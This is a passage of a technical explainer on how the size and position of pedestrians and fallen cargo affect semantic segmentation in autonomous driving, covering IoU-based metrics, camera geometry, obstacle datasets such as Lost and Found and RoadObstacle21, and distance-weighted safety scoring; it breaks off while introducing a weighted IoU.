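# Testing how the position and size of pedestrians and fallen cargo affect semantic segmentation in autonomous driving

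## What is tested, and why an object's position and size matter

Semantic segmentation assigns one class label, such as road, building, car or pedestrian, to every pixel of an image. In autonomous driving, neural networks do this for camera frames. The most widely used benchmark for city driving is Cityscapes, which has 5,000 finely labelled street photographs of 2048 × 1024 pixels and 19 classes. Researchers who test these networks for safety focus on objects a car must not hit, mainly pedestrians and fallen cargo (boxes, tyres, pallets and other small items lying on the road). These safety-critical objects take up little of the picture. Some researchers test how well a network still segments them when their position, size or surroundings change, and whether retraining can fix the weaknesses found.

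Semantic segmentation is one of several ways to describe a road scene. Object detection puts a box around each object and names its class. Instance segmentation gives each pedestrian or car its own pixel mask. 3D occupancy prediction divides the space around the car into small cubes and predicts which are occupied, and by what. In *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?*, Huang, Berrio and colleagues (2025) point out the limitation that semantic segmentation does not tell instances apart, so two pedestrians standing shoulder to shoulder form a single region.

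Singh and Da Vitoria Lobo (2026), in *Urban State Representation for Autonomous Mobility*, still list semantic segmentation, along with 3D detection and occupancy prediction, among the first things a driving system extracts from its sensor data. Much of the recent interest has gone to occupancy. *Gaussian Based Adaptive Multi-Modal 3D Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2026) gives the usual reason, that detection alone reduces every shape to a cuboid and leaves a blind spot in perception. An occupancy grid can also record an object of no known class as occupied but unlabelled space. This matters for fallen cargo because no list of classes can cover everything that might fall off a lorry.

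Perception tests can still be useful when a driving system is trained end to end. Developers train such a system in one piece, from sensor data to driving decisions, and it needs no label map in between. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla replaced its modular code with an end-to-end design, and Wayve trains a single network for the whole driving task. Waymo also trains end to end, but its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that also outputs objects, semantic attributes and elements of the road layout, partly so that the company can check the model's correctness while the car drives. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) favours a few large models over many specialised ones, but rejects going purely from pixels to steering commands because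 it is hard to understand how such a system reaches a decision. Understanding AI notes that engineers can test a perception module by comparing its output with what they know is in the scene.

Waymo's own account of its architecture does not list a per-pixel label map among the outputs. Its cars also carry lidar and radar, so a car may still avoid a box that a camera network misses. Segmentation tests therefore evaluate one component rather than the whole driving system.

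### How a good score can hide a missed object

Pixel accuracy, the share of pixels labeled correctly, is nearly useless for testing whether a network detects small obstacles. A 2048 × 1024 frame has 2,097,152 pixels. An obstacle that covers 0.12% of them, a share found in test sets of fallen cargo, takes up about 2,500 pixels, the area of a 50 × 50 square. If the network labels the whole obstacle as road and every other pixel correctly, its pixel accuracy is still 99.88%.

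Intersection over union (IoU) is stricter. For one class, it is the number of pixels that the prediction and the ground truth (the human labels) share, divided by the number that either of them covers:

IoU = correct pixels / (correct pixels + false alarms + omissions)

The lost obstacle correctly gets an IoU of 0, but the road's IoU hardly changes. An average Cityscapes frame has about 685,000 road pixels (Choi, Kim and Choo, 2020, *Cars Can't Fly up in the Sky*), so 2,500 pixels falsely labelled as road lower the IoU of an otherwise perfect road segmentation only to 0.996.

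Most papers then report the mean IoU (mIoU), the average over all classes. A model that scored 1 on 19 classes and 0 on a twentieth class for obstacles would have an mIoU of 0.95, well above the 0.832 that the best model of Choi and colleagues reached on the Cityscapes test set. Cityscapes itself has no such obstacle class among its 19, so its mIoU does not directly measure how well a model segments a dropped tyre.

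A missed object is harder to define than a wrong pixel, because semantic segmentation labels pixels without separating individual objects. Suppose two pedestrians of equal size are in view. The pedestrian IoU is 0.5 whether the network outlines one perfectly and misses the other or finds half of each. These failures are very different on a road, since a planner may well brake for half a pedestrian. To count misses, a tester needs the outline of each object and a threshold below which an object counts as missed. The most lenient threshold counts an object as missed only if none of its pixels are correct, but testers can set a stricter one. In object detection, as Huang and colleagues note, a prediction commonly has to reach an IoU of 0.5 with the true box.

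Pooling adds to the problem. Benchmarks usually add up the pixels of a class over all test images before they divide, so large objects dominate the result. A pedestrian at 10 m fills about 25 times as many pixels as the same pedestrian at 50 m. A network could lose a good many distant pedestrians and make up for it with neat outlines of a few near ones. (Some metrics weight an error by the danger it creates instead of by its area.)

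IoU has a further property that matters whenever someone changes an object's size. Take a rectangular object *w* pixels wide and a prediction of exactly the right shape, displaced sideways by *s* pixels. The height cancels out, and

IoU = (w − s) / (w + s)

A shift of one pixel lowers the IoU of a 20 × 20 object by about 0.10 (19/21 is 0.905) and that of a 200 × 200 object by about 0.01 (199/201 is 0.990). For an object 8 pixels wide, the loss is 0.22. With an IoU threshold of 0.5, the 8-pixel object counts as missed after a shift of three pixels, while the 200-pixel object still counts as found after a shift of 66. Human annotators do not draw outlines to the exact pixel, so part of this loss can come from the labels.

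Lower IoU on smaller objects therefore does not by itself show that the network is worse at recognising them, because some of the drop comes from how IoU is calculated. Saha and Roy Dipta (2023) built *SeeBel*, a tool that helps with the first half of such an analysis. It runs a trained network over Cityscapes, computes the IoU and pixel area of each labelled mask, and plots one against the other by class. To fit their graphics card, they first halved the width and height of the images to 1024 × 512. This is a common compromise, but it shrinks an object 8 pixels across to 4 pixels before the network processes it.

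### Size and position on a flat road

How small do these objects get? Take a camera that looks straight ahead over a flat road. Let *f* be its focal length in pixels, *H* the true height of an object and *Z* its distance. By similar triangles, the height of the object in the image is

h = f × H / Z

With *f* = 2,000 pixels, a box 0.2 m high at a distance of 50 m appears 8 pixels high, and a 1.7 m pedestrian at the same distance appears 68 pixels high. Height and width in the image are both inversely proportional to distance, so area falls with the square of the distance. A box as wide as it is high covers 64 pixels, or 0.003% of a 2048 × 1024 frame, which is about a fortieth of the area of the obstacle in the accuracy example. At 100 km/h, the car reaches the box in 1.8 seconds.

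The same triangles determine where the object stands in the image. If the camera is mounted at height *C*, the point where the object touches the road lies

v = f × C / Z

rows below the horizon. Dividing the first equation by the second removes both the distance and the focal length:

h = v × H / C

So once the camera height is known, the row in which an object meets the road fixes how large it can plausibly be. A camera 1.5 m above the road, with the same focal length of 2,000 pixels, gives these values:

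| Distance | Rows below horizon | Box of 0.2 m | Pedestrian of 1.7 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 300 | 40 pixels | 340 pixels |
| 25 m | 120 | 16 pixels | 136 pixels |
| 50 m | 60 | 8 pixels | 68 pixels |
| 100 m | 30 | 4 pixels | 34 pixels |

If a tester cuts out the pedestrian at 10 m and pastes the figure, without resizing it, so that its feet are 60 rows below the horizon, the pedestrian appears to be 8.5 m tall. A network that fails on this image has failed on a scene no car will encounter. A fair test has to change size and position together, or at least keep them to combinations the geometry allows.

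The rule is only approximate. Roads slope, children are shorter than 1.7 m, and a parked car often hides the feet that would mark the contact point. Braking also tips the camera. With this focal length, one degree of pitch moves the horizon by about 35 rows. If the old horizon were still used, the pedestrian who is actually 50 m away would be estimated to be 120 m away and about 4 m tall.

The camera's mounting also matters. In *Automated Evaluation of Semantic Segmentation Robustness for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Berrio and colleagues (2018) tilted their front camera 15 degrees downwards, so that the lowest image row met flat ground 1.4 m ahead of the vehicle. For the level camera in the table, which has the horizon halfway up a 1024-row image, the lowest row meets the ground almost 6 m away. What a network learns about rows and sizes from one car may therefore be wrong for another. Zhou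 and colleagues name sensor configuration as one reason models trained on public datasets usually adapt badly to new places, and they fine-tuned their own model on about 200 locally labelled images.

### Why accuracy can depend on position

There are good reasons to doubt that, in practice, a convolutional network responds to a pedestrian the same way on the left of an image as on the right, or near the bottom as near the middle. In principle it should, because it slides the same small filters over the whole image.

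The plainest reason position matters is the training data. Choi and colleagues cut the Cityscapes training images into three horizontal bands and counted the pixels of each class. Road makes up 36.9% of the pixels overall, but 0.006% of the upper third (38 pixels in an average frame) and 87.9% of the lower third (480,000 pixels). Small objects are concentrated in the middle band and large ones lie lower down, roughly as the flat-road geometry predicts. They also computed the entropy of the class distribution, which measures how uncertain the label of a random pixel is. It falls from 1.84 for the whole image to an average of 1.26 once the band is known, and to 0.51 in the lower third.

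A program that labelled every pixel in the lower third "road" without analysing the image would therefore be right on almost nine in ten of them. Fallen cargo close to the car lies in this zone, where the label statistics most strongly favour "road". These statistics indicate what training encourages a network to learn, but whether the network has learned it still has to be measured.

Image borders are a less obvious cause. A 3 × 3 filter centred on an edge pixel extends past the frame, and most networks fill the gap with zeros (zero padding). In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) began with a traffic-light detector that found a clearly visible light in one video frame and missed it in the next, although little had changed except a small vertical shift. They gave the network an all-zero input and examined the average activation in each layer. It was uniform in the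 first layer, but the second had a deviation one pixel wide along the borders, which thickened and spread inwards as lines in later layers.

Those lines coincided with the failures. When a traffic light fell into one horizontal band, the detector scored it at 7%, far below the cut-off. When the researchers shifted the same photograph up or down, the score was high again. They then mapped the scores for a single light placed at one location after another and found a continuous blind strip. Switching to symmetric padding, which fills the gap with mirrored values from the border, removed the strip and made the scores nearly constant.

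Image size also plays a part. Where a network halves its resolution, the filter moves two pixels at a time, and for many image sizes it uses the zero padding on only the top and left sides. Common ResNet and MobileNet classifiers use the padding evenly on all four sides only if the image's width and height both have the form 32*a* + 1. The traditional 224 × 224 doesn't meet this condition, and neither do 2048 and 1024. Retraining a ResNet-50 at 225 × 225, with no added image content, raised its accuracy on the ImageNet photo collection from 75.65% to 76.01%. All five models tried showed a small gain.

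Alsallakh and colleagues say that similar problems arise in semantic segmentation, but the 7% figure comes from one box detector, and we can't assume that every segmentation network has the same strip. Detecting the edge of the image is probably widespread among networks, though. *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) estimates that 1% to 3% of a model's complexity goes into this, and that most models trained with fixed padding likely contain neurons that do it. Detecting the edge gives a network at least some information about where an object is in the frame.

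Designers also deliberately build position information into networks because it improves segmentation. Choi and colleagues proposed HANet (height-driven attention network), an add-on that averages the network's features along each row, reduces the result to 16 horizontal strips, and uses them to compute weights that strengthen or weaken each feature according to its height in the image. The computation also includes an explicit code for vertical position. On the Cityscapes validation images, HANet raised the mIoU of one ResNet-101 model from 77.80% to 79.31%. Without the position code, the model reached only 78.25%, so most of the gain depended on that code. In the last layer, the learned weights followed the real distribution of classes by height, with road emphasised in the middle and lower rows and sky in the upper ones.

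A height prior may improve a model's benchmark score while making the model less safe. The prior is correct on average, which raises the score, but any errors it causes would fall on objects in unusual places, which by definition contribute few pixels to the score. HANet was evidently designed with some risk of this kind in mind, since its training jitters the height code by up to two positions to prevent too tight a coupling between position and object. But its accuracy was measured on ordinary validation images, where the prior mostly holds. The gains therefore show that position is useful information, but not how well the model would segment a pedestrian in a row where pedestrians are rare.

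### Two meanings of "spatial robustness"

Measuring how a pedestrian's position affects segmentation requires moving the pedestrian. Researchers call this a test of spatial robustness, but they also use that term for a different experiment.

Placement robustness is how well a network's accuracy on an object holds up when the object's position, size or aspect ratio in the scene changes. For example, a tester moves a pedestrian from the pavement to the middle of the lane, scales the figure to fit the new position, and checks whether the network still labels it as a pedestrian. The test does not add noise or other corruption to the image. The traffic-light detector failed a test of this type. VASS, a system from researchers at Bosch, automates such tests for segmentation networks.

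Regional robustness is how well a network's accuracy holds, inside and outside a region of the image, when only that region is corrupted, for example by noise or blur. Nothing in the scene moves. Mud on the left side of a lens is a rough physical equivalent. Accuracy outside the region matters because networks use the rest of the scene as context for recognizing an object, so damage on the left can in principle make a network miss a pedestrian on the right. A network can pass this test and fail one that varies an object's position and size, or the reverse, and a paper that reports "spatial robustness" without further explanation could mean either. Neither test covers changes in weather or light across the whole frame, such as those Zhou and colleagues studied.

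Either kind of test can try many changes and report the average result, or search for the change that harms the model's output most. The search produces adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately changed, within stated limits, to make the model err. In the best-known kind, each pixel value may change only by a small amount, so the image looks unchanged to a human. A spatial adversarial example instead changes an object's position or size. The changed scene must remain plausible, and the flat-road equation sets part of that limit.

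The choice between average and worst-case performance matters. If a network misses every pedestrian in a strip covering 5% of all plausible positions but performs perfectly elsewhere, its average score across positions is still 95%. A worst-case search would find the failure, but it would not show how narrow the strip is.

Moving an object also changes how large it appears and what is behind it. A pedestrian moved from the pavement into the lane, for example, occupies different rows of the image, at a different size, and against asphalt instead of shopfronts. If the segmentation then fails, any of these changes could be the cause, and each would need a different fix.

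## Fallen cargo as a test: the Lost and Found dataset and its successors

The most direct way to test a network on fallen cargo is to put real objects on real roads and photograph them. Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016), from the carmaker Daimler and two German universities, did this in *Lost and Found* and released what they believed to be the first public dataset devoted mainly to small road hazards. As motivation, they cited two American figures: a 2004 American Automobile Association report that road debris caused 25,000 crashes a year, and statistics from the federal road safety agency NHTSA showing about 150 deaths in 2011 in accidents involving lost hazardous cargo. Both figures are old, and since one counts crashes and the other deaths, they don't show whether the problem is growing.

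Lost and Found consists of 112 stereo video sequences (paired recordings from two cameras 21 cm apart) from 13 street scenes. It has 37 types of obstacle, including a pallet, a tyre, a football and a child's ride-on car. The team chose difficult conditions on purpose, such as uneven roads, long distances and strong changes of light. Annotators labelled every tenth frame, 2,104 in total, and the team split them by place:

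| Part | Sequences | Labelled frames | Locations | Obstacle types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training and validation | 51 | 1,036 | 8 | 28 |
| Test | 61 | 1,068 | 5 | 35 (9 of them new) |

None of the test streets appear in the training data, but 26 of the 35 test obstacles do. A network trained on this data is therefore tested mostly on familiar obstacles in new streets.

Annotators traced every obstacle finely and gave each one its own number. They outlined the free road only coarsely and did not divide the rest of the scene into classes. This saves a lot of work, but a network can mistake a hedge for an obstacle without losing points. Pinggera and colleagues excluded objects lower than 5 cm from their results because they considered them harmless.

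Pinggera and colleagues' own detector, which wasn't a neural network, tested whether a flat or an upright surface better explained the difference between the left and right camera views in each small patch of the image. It could find obstacles 5 cm high at a distance of 20 m, where they appear less than 6 pixels tall with this camera's focal length of 2,300 pixels. Across the test set, it recovered about 40% of an obstacle's pixels on average, with three false alarms per frame. This average weights every obstacle equally so that large ones don't dominate it.

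### From Lost and Found to RoadObstacle21

Unlike the stereo method, a segmentation network must assign a fallen tyre to one of its training classes, even though none of them fits. In anomaly segmentation, researchers address this by also computing an anomaly score, which measures how poorly each pixel fits the known classes. The simplest version, maximum softmax, is one minus the probability of the most likely class. A pixel scores 0.02 if the network gives road a probability of 98%, and 0.60 if it gives road 40% and car 35%.

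The Fishyscapes benchmark relabelled a selection of Lost and Found images more carefully and added synthetic objects to other street scenes. It kept its test labels private and ran a public leaderboard. In *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) considered this still too narrow because the real images contained few kinds of object and the synthetic ones did not represent what happens on roads. They built a benchmark with two tracks. In one, the network has to find objects outside the Cityscapes classes anywhere in the image. In the other, it has to find anything on the road that a car cannot drive over, whether or not its class is known.

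The dataset for the road track, RoadObstacle21, has 327 test images from Switzerland and Germany with 388 labelled obstacles of 31 types, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. The obstacles lie on gravel, brick, cracked asphalt and wet roads, some in snow or at night. Road pixels surround each one, and the evaluation ignores everything outside the road.

Chan and colleagues also cleaned up Lost and Found, producing LostAndFound-NoKnown. The original annotators had marked children and bicycles as obstacles, although Cityscapes has classes for both. A network that correctly labelled a child as a person would therefore give the child a low anomaly score, which the benchmark would count as a miss. Removing these images and the faulty annotations reduced the test part from 1,203 images with 1,864 obstacles to 1,043 images with 1,709 (the released test part is larger than the one in the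 2016 paper). This makes comparisons between methods fairer, but because the children are gone, a score on this version doesn't measure how well a method handles pedestrians in the road.

### Scoring pixels and scoring objects

For the pixel-level scores, a pixel is flagged as obstacle if its anomaly score is above a threshold. Precision is the share of flagged pixels that belong to an obstacle, and recall is the share of obstacle pixels that are flagged. Lowering the threshold raises recall and usually lowers precision. The benchmark's main pixel-level score, the AuPRC, is the area under the curve of precision against recall across all thresholds. A perfect method reaches 100%, while random anomaly scores reach roughly the share of obstacle pixels among all evaluated pixels, which is 0.3% on RoadObstacle21.

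The other pixel score, the false positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95), is the share of free-road pixels that a method wrongly flags when its threshold is set low enough to catch 95% of obstacle pixels. Small values can mislead because the images contain far more road than obstacle. The best method in the 2021 paper had an FPR95 of 0.8% on RoadObstacle21, where free road fills 39% of the images and obstacles fill 0.12%. It therefore wrongly flagged about two and a half times as many road pixels as there were obstacle pixels.

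For the object-level scores, Chan and colleagues treat each connected group of obstacle pixels as one obstacle. Let *k* be a true obstacle, *P* all predicted patches that touch it, and *A* the pixels of all the other true obstacles. The adjusted intersection over union is

sIoU(k) = |k ∩ P| / |(k ∪ P) \ A|

Taking *A* out of the denominator means that one patch drawn over two neighbouring obstacles isn't penalised for covering both. A car needs to know where the road is blocked more than it needs an exact count of the objects. An obstacle counts as found (a true positive, TP) if its sIoU exceeds a threshold τ, and as missed (a false negative, FN) otherwise. A predicted patch counts as a false alarm (FP) if the share of its pixels that lie on true obstacles is τ or less. The three counts combine into

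F1 = 2 TP / (2 TP + FN + FP)

and the benchmark averages F1 over eleven values of τ, from 0.25 to 0.75.

In a small example, a box covers 100 pixels, a tyre 60 and a stone 25, with a strip of 20 road pixels between the box and the tyre. The network predicts one patch of 150 pixels over the whole box, the strip and half the tyre. It misses the stone and flags a puddle of 60 pixels.

| Obstacle | Pixels found | Ordinary IoU | sIoU |
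|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 100 of 100 | 100/150 = 0.67 | 100/120 = 0.83 |
| Tyre | 30 of 60 | 30/180 = 0.17 | 30/80 = 0.38 |
| Stone | 0 of 25 | 0 | 0 |

The puddle counts as a false alarm, but the large patch does not, because 130 of its 150 pixels lie on obstacles. At τ = 0.25, the network finds two obstacles, misses one and raises one false alarm, so F1 = 4/6 = 0.67. At τ = 0.5, the tyre also counts as a miss, and F1 falls to 2/5 = 0.40. The average F1 over all eleven thresholds is 0.47. The same formula applied to pixels gives 0.66, because the stone barely affects the pixel-level score.

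Chan and colleagues describe their object-level scores as insensitive to size. The scores do weight all obstacles equally, so a stone counts as much as a pallet, but sIoU is still an overlap ratio. As with ordinary IoU, a shift of a few pixels therefore lowers the score of a small obstacle far more than that of a large one.

The two kinds of score can differ widely for the same method. The best method in the 2021 comparison, maximized entropy, retrains a Cityscapes network on extra photographs of unrelated objects so that its output becomes uncertain on them. On RoadObstacle21 it had an AuPRC of 85.1%, but at τ = 0.5 it failed to outline 177 of the 388 obstacles adequately and raised 158 false alarms. Its average F1 was 54.2%, compared with 6.9% for maximum softmax on a similar network without this retraining. On the Cityscapes validation images, the retrained network's mIoU was one point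 below the other network's 90.3%. Retraining therefore improved obstacle detection on this benchmark with little loss in ordinary segmentation.

Two choices in the evaluation make these numbers somewhat optimistic. By default, the benchmark uses the anomaly threshold that gives each method its best pixel-level F1, but a car has no labels for finding that threshold. The benchmark also deletes predicted patches smaller than 50 pixels, although the smallest labelled obstacle covers 18, so even a perfect outline of that obstacle would be deleted. In practice, the deletion seems to help more than it hurts. Without it, maximized entropy missed the same number of obstacles at τ = 0.5 but produced 758 false alarms.

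### Where the obstacles are and how large they appear

Obstacles make up 0.12% of all pixels in both RoadObstacle21 and LostAndFound-NoKnown, the cleaned version of Lost and Found. The average obstacle in the cleaned version covers 0.08% of the image, or about 1,700 pixels. A 20 cm box covers the same area when it is 11 m from this camera. Obstacle sizes vary widely, and in RoadObstacle21 they range from 18 to 77,435 pixels. Chan and colleagues divided the obstacles into eight size groups and found that the methods missed every pixel of far more small obstacles than large ones.

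Less is known about positions. Chan and colleagues mapped how often each image location belongs to an obstacle. They found that obstacles are more spread out in RoadObstacle21 than in Lost and Found, which implies that their distances also vary more. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (Rai, Karthik and colleagues, 2025) includes similar maps for several video datasets. The obstacles are mostly in the middle of the road in Lost and Found and in SOS, a newer German collection, but tend to lie along the edges in LidarSOD, an Indian dataset.

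These maps are a rough guide. They count pixels, so one pallet close to the car outweighs dozens of distant stones. Lost and Found also has fewer distinct placements than frames, because many frames show the same obstacle in the same street from almost the same distance. Its 1,709 test obstacles come from at most a few dozen recorded drives.

A network can therefore score well on such a set without being robust to placement. One that misses every obstacle near the kerb scores only slightly lower if the set has few obstacles there, and no lower if it has none. Weighting every object equally doesn't fix this, because rare positions contribute few objects.

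Comparing scores on LostAndFound-NoKnown and RoadObstacle21 can't show how much of the difference, if any, is due to obstacle position. The obstacles take up the same share of the image in both datasets and are spread differently, but the road surfaces, weather and objects differ too. One method, learned embedding density, models what the internal features of Cityscapes images normally look like and flags unusual ones. Its AuPRC was 61.7% on LostAndFound-NoKnown and 0.8% on RoadObstacle21, while that of maximized entropy rose from 77.9% to 85.1%. Chan and colleagues attribute the drop in learned embedding density's score to the road surfaces, which is plausible because Lost and Found was recorded with the same setup as Cityscapes and on similar streets.

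### Results from 2025 and 2026

Rai and colleagues tested image-based and video-based methods on four sets of road videos. None of the methods was trained on labelled road obstacles, though several had learned from street scenes with objects pasted in. The table gives the best value in each column, and these values often come from different methods. The team assembled the AsRO set from Chinese traffic videos, with cones, poles, tricycles and dustbins as obstacles.

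| Dataset | Best FPR95 (lower is better) | Best AuPRC | Best average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost and Found | 6.2% | 60.5% | 46.7% |
| SOS | 3.7% | 86.2% | 32.0% |
| LidarSOD | 25.6% | 14.0% | 14.9% |
| AsRO | 3.9% | 2.1% | 0.5% |

CC-SAM2, which adds a decoder for the Cityscapes classes to the general-purpose segmentation model SAM 2, had the lowest false positive rate on all four sets. But its F1 on Lost and Found was only 14.7%, far below that of the best image-based method. RbA, which had the best AuPRC on SOS, had an F1 of 7.5% there. Good pixel scores evidently still don't guarantee that a method finds separate objects.

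Results are much worse on LidarSOD, where the obstacles lie at the roadside, than on Lost and Found. Again, the difference can't be clearly attributed to position, because the LidarSOD images also come from another country and another camera, and many are dark or blurred. Rai and colleagues removed obstacles smaller than 225 pixels from Lost and Found and SOS, and those smaller than 100 pixels from LidarSOD. A 20 cm box in Lost and Found falls below this limit beyond about 31 m. The scores in the table therefore exclude the distant obstacles that a driver on a fast road would most need to know about early.

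The ISSU dataset separates some of these influences. Laskar, Vojíř and colleagues presented it at the CVPR conference in 2025, in *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns*. The images come from crowded Indian roads, and annotators labelled the 19 Cityscapes classes along with unknown objects on the road or within 2 m of it. The dataset has a training set from the same roads, a static test set of 980 images, and a test set of 1,140 labelled video frames from a cheaper dashboard camera.

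This design let the team change the training data while keeping the test images fixed. On the road area of the static set, RbA had an FPR95 of 1.7% when trained on Indian roads and 68.9% when trained on Cityscapes. For PixOOD, which judges individual pixels instead of whole regions, the same change raised the FPR95 only from 4.3% to 5.1%. Across the whole image, the FPR95 of the Indian-trained RbA rose from 3.4% by day to 74.4% in poor light, although its average precision (essentially the AuPRC) fell only from 79.6% to 75.4%. Most of that difference comes from the hardest few per cent of obstacle pixels.

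Laskar and colleagues also grouped the unknown objects by size, after excluding those smaller than 7 × 7 pixels. EAM, one of the stronger methods, had an F1 of 17% for the smallest group, 40% for the next, 74% for large objects and 68% for very large ones. The score drops for the last group because the methods have trouble covering a very large object completely. PixOOD's F1 fell from 51% for large objects to 20% for very large ones. A test that only shrinks obstacles would miss this failure.

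In *DriveOSS*, the newest of these datasets, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) label lidar points rather than camera pixels. They recorded 52 scenes in clear, cloudy, rainy and snowy weather and at night, placing some of the unknown objects on or beside the road and coming across others while driving. The best method, LIDO, had an FPR95 of 32.7%. The researchers then fixed each method's threshold on the validation scenes, as a carmaker would have to, and applied it to the test scenes. LIDO had the highest IoU for unknown objects, at only 1.07%, and its average IoU for the known classes fell from 41.0% to 23.0% because it relabelled so many ordinary points as unknown.

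The 1.07% is low partly because the team set the threshold to catch 95% of the unknown points. The test scans contain only about 300 such points each, so false alarms far outnumber them. The methods cannot yet reach high recall on this data without too many false alarms, but the result is little evidence of how well they would do with a stricter threshold. Yan and colleagues also found that adding camera images did not consistently help find unknown objects. For one network, it made all five anomaly scores worse.

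### Position remains uncontrolled

Researchers can use these newer datasets to compare results by object size, light, camera or country, but only by sorting existing images into groups. The small and large objects they compare are usually different objects, in different places, on different roads. None of these teams reports photographing one object at a planned series of positions while keeping everything else the same.

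The video sequences come closest to isolating the effects of position and size. As the car approaches a tyre, the tyre grows and moves down the image, roughly as the flat-road equation predicts, while the street stays the same. Researchers could plot the tyre's sIoU against distance. But its size and image row change together, and its position across the lane stays fixed. The sequence can't show whether the network would have found the same tyre a metre further left, half on the kerb, or standing upright.

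Photographing each of the 37 obstacle types in Lost and Found at ten positions across the road and five distances, in each of the 13 scenes, would require 24,050 labelled images, more than ten times as many as the dataset has. VASS moves the dataset's objects in software instead. The later study of shadows over fallen cargo also uses Lost and Found.

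## Scoring errors by where they fall and whom they concern

The object-level scores for fallen cargo weight every obstacle equally, so missing a tyre in the car's own lane lowers a network's score no more than missing one on the far side of a junction. Cheng, Knoll and Liao (2021), in *Safety Metrics for Semantic Segmentation in Autonomous Driving*, proposed a test that can distinguish between these errors. They argue that the same number of wrongly labelled pixels can be more dangerous in one image than in another, depending on where the errors are and whether they cluster.

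They begin with two formulas that take no account of either. The prediction correctness metric (pcm) is the pixel accuracy of a single image of L × W pixels:

pcm = correctly labelled pixels / (L × W)

The perturbation robustness metric (prm) measures how much of this accuracy a small change to the image can destroy. Let *S* be the pixels that the network labels correctly at first, and *P*(δ) the pixels it labels wrongly after a change δ. If no pixel value may change by more than Δ, then

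prm = max |S ∩ P(δ)| / |S|, over all changes δ within the limit Δ

If the network labels 900 pixels correctly and the worst permitted change makes it mislabel 90 of them, the prm is 0.1. Lower values are better. However, the change that causes the most errors may affect only the sky, while another causes fewer errors but makes the network miss a pedestrian.

In their safety test, Cheng and colleagues therefore look for clusters of wrong pixels. They assume that an isolated wrong pixel is harmless because it covers so little. With a camera whose 1,080 rows span 10 m at a distance of 50 m, for example, one pixel covers less than 1 cm. They also assume that errors along an object's outline are tolerable if the planning software keeps a margin around objects, and that errors ahead of the car matter more than errors near the edge of the picture.

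The program first deletes errors outside a critical region chosen by the tester. It then deletes errors on the outline of a labelled object where the network gave a pixel the class from the other side of the outline. Finally, it slides square windows over the remaining errors and reports "unsafe" if wrong pixels fill at least a share α of any window. The smallest window is the size of the smallest object that could matter for safety.

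Checking only the smallest window can miss a failure in a larger one. Suppose the four corner pixels of a 3 × 3 square are wrong and α is 0.4. Each 2 × 2 window contains at most one wrong pixel, a share of 0.25, but the share in the 3 × 3 window is 0.44. Trying every size would be slow, so the program skips sizes that cannot fail. If an image has 10,000 wrong pixels and α is 0.5, a window 142 pixels wide would be less than half full even if it contained all of them, so the program tries 141. If no window of that size contains more than 1,000 wrong pixels, no smaller window can either, and the next size that could fail is 44.

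An image of 100 × 100 pixels with 25 errors has a pcm of 0.9975 wherever the errors lie. With a smallest window of 5 × 5 and an α of 0.5, the first window size that could fail is 7 × 7. If the errors are 20 pixels apart, such a window holds at most one of them, and the verdict is "safe". If they form a solid block in the middle of a pedestrian ahead of the car, they fill 51% of a 7 × 7 window, and the verdict is "unsafe". The image would pass if the same block lay outside the critical region.

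Under the rule about outlines, a small object can count as safe even when the network has missed it completely. Suppose the 25 pixels are a whole object of 5 × 5 pixels that the network has labelled as the surrounding road. Sixteen of them lie on the outline, so the program deletes them. The nine that remain fill 36% of the smallest window, so the object counts as safe.

Cheng and colleagues trained a U-Net-style network on Cityscapes. Their critical region was the lower 70% of the image's height and the middle 60% of its width, the smallest window was 20 × 20 pixels, and α was 0.5. Of the two images they present, the test classified the one with the higher pcm (0.86) as unsafe and the other (0.84) as safe. The test can therefore reverse the order given by pixel accuracy, but this result doesn't show that it is a better guide to danger. To extend the test to robustness, they suggest checking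 the density of errors again after a perturbation, but they describe this only in words and did not test it.

With these settings, and with no other errors nearby, a square object that the network misses completely counts as safe unless it is at least 17 pixels wide. For a camera with a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a 20 cm box is narrower than that beyond about 24 m. A tester checking for fallen cargo would need a smaller window and have to accept more alarms. Cheng and colleagues do not fix the window size, but they suggest narrow rectangles for thin objects such as pedestrians.

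### Misses within braking distance

In *Software architecture for human-centered reliability assessment for neural networks in autonomous driving*, Brüggemann, Chan and colleagues (2021) graded missed pedestrians by their distance from the car in metres rather than by image region. The grade depends on whether the car could reach the pedestrian while braking from 50 km/h or less. Three zones extend 12.5 m (emergency braking), 25 m (normal braking) and 50 m (delayed normal braking) ahead of the car. They are wide enough to cover the curves it could drive, including the tighter ones possible at lower speeds.

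This requires a separate mask for each pedestrian, a depth value for each pixel and the car's speed. The team had all of these because it used computer-generated street scenes, 50 images with 893 pedestrians. The network was a DeepLabV3+ model with an mIoU of 83.5% on Cityscapes. To measure how much of each pedestrian it found, they used the same adjusted IoU as the RoadObstacle21 benchmark. The zones overlap, so each row below includes the rows under it:

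| Area | Pedestrians | Missed entirely | Adjusted IoU of 50% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole dataset | 893 | 244 (27%) | 659 (74%) |
| 50 m zone | 305 | 15 (5%) | 125 (41%) |
| 25 m zone | 95 | 1 (1%) | 12 (13%) |
| 12.5 m zone | 32 | 1 (3%) | 3 (9%) |

Only 15 of the 244 complete misses count as relevant. The one within 12.5 m is the most serious, because at 50 km/h even emergency braking would come too late. Brüggemann and colleagues tested only one network, so they used the zones to classify its errors, not to compare models.

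The low miss rate inside the zones depends heavily on where the zones end, since the network found fewer pedestrians at greater distances. Only the largest zone allows for a delay before the car brakes. Brüggemann and colleagues call the zones placeholders for areas that later research should establish. They justify ignoring a distant miss by arguing that it becomes dangerous only if the network keeps missing the pedestrian in later frames. That is reasonable, but they evaluated single images, so they couldn't check whether this happens.

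### Weighting every pixel

A zone has a hard edge, so a pedestrian at 49 m counts and one at 51 m does not. Breitenstein, Heidecker and colleagues (2023), in *What Does Really Count?*, give each pixel *i* a weight *w*(*i*) instead, and change the IoU of a class to

weighted IoU = correct pixels / (correct pixels + sum of w(i) over all wrong pixels)

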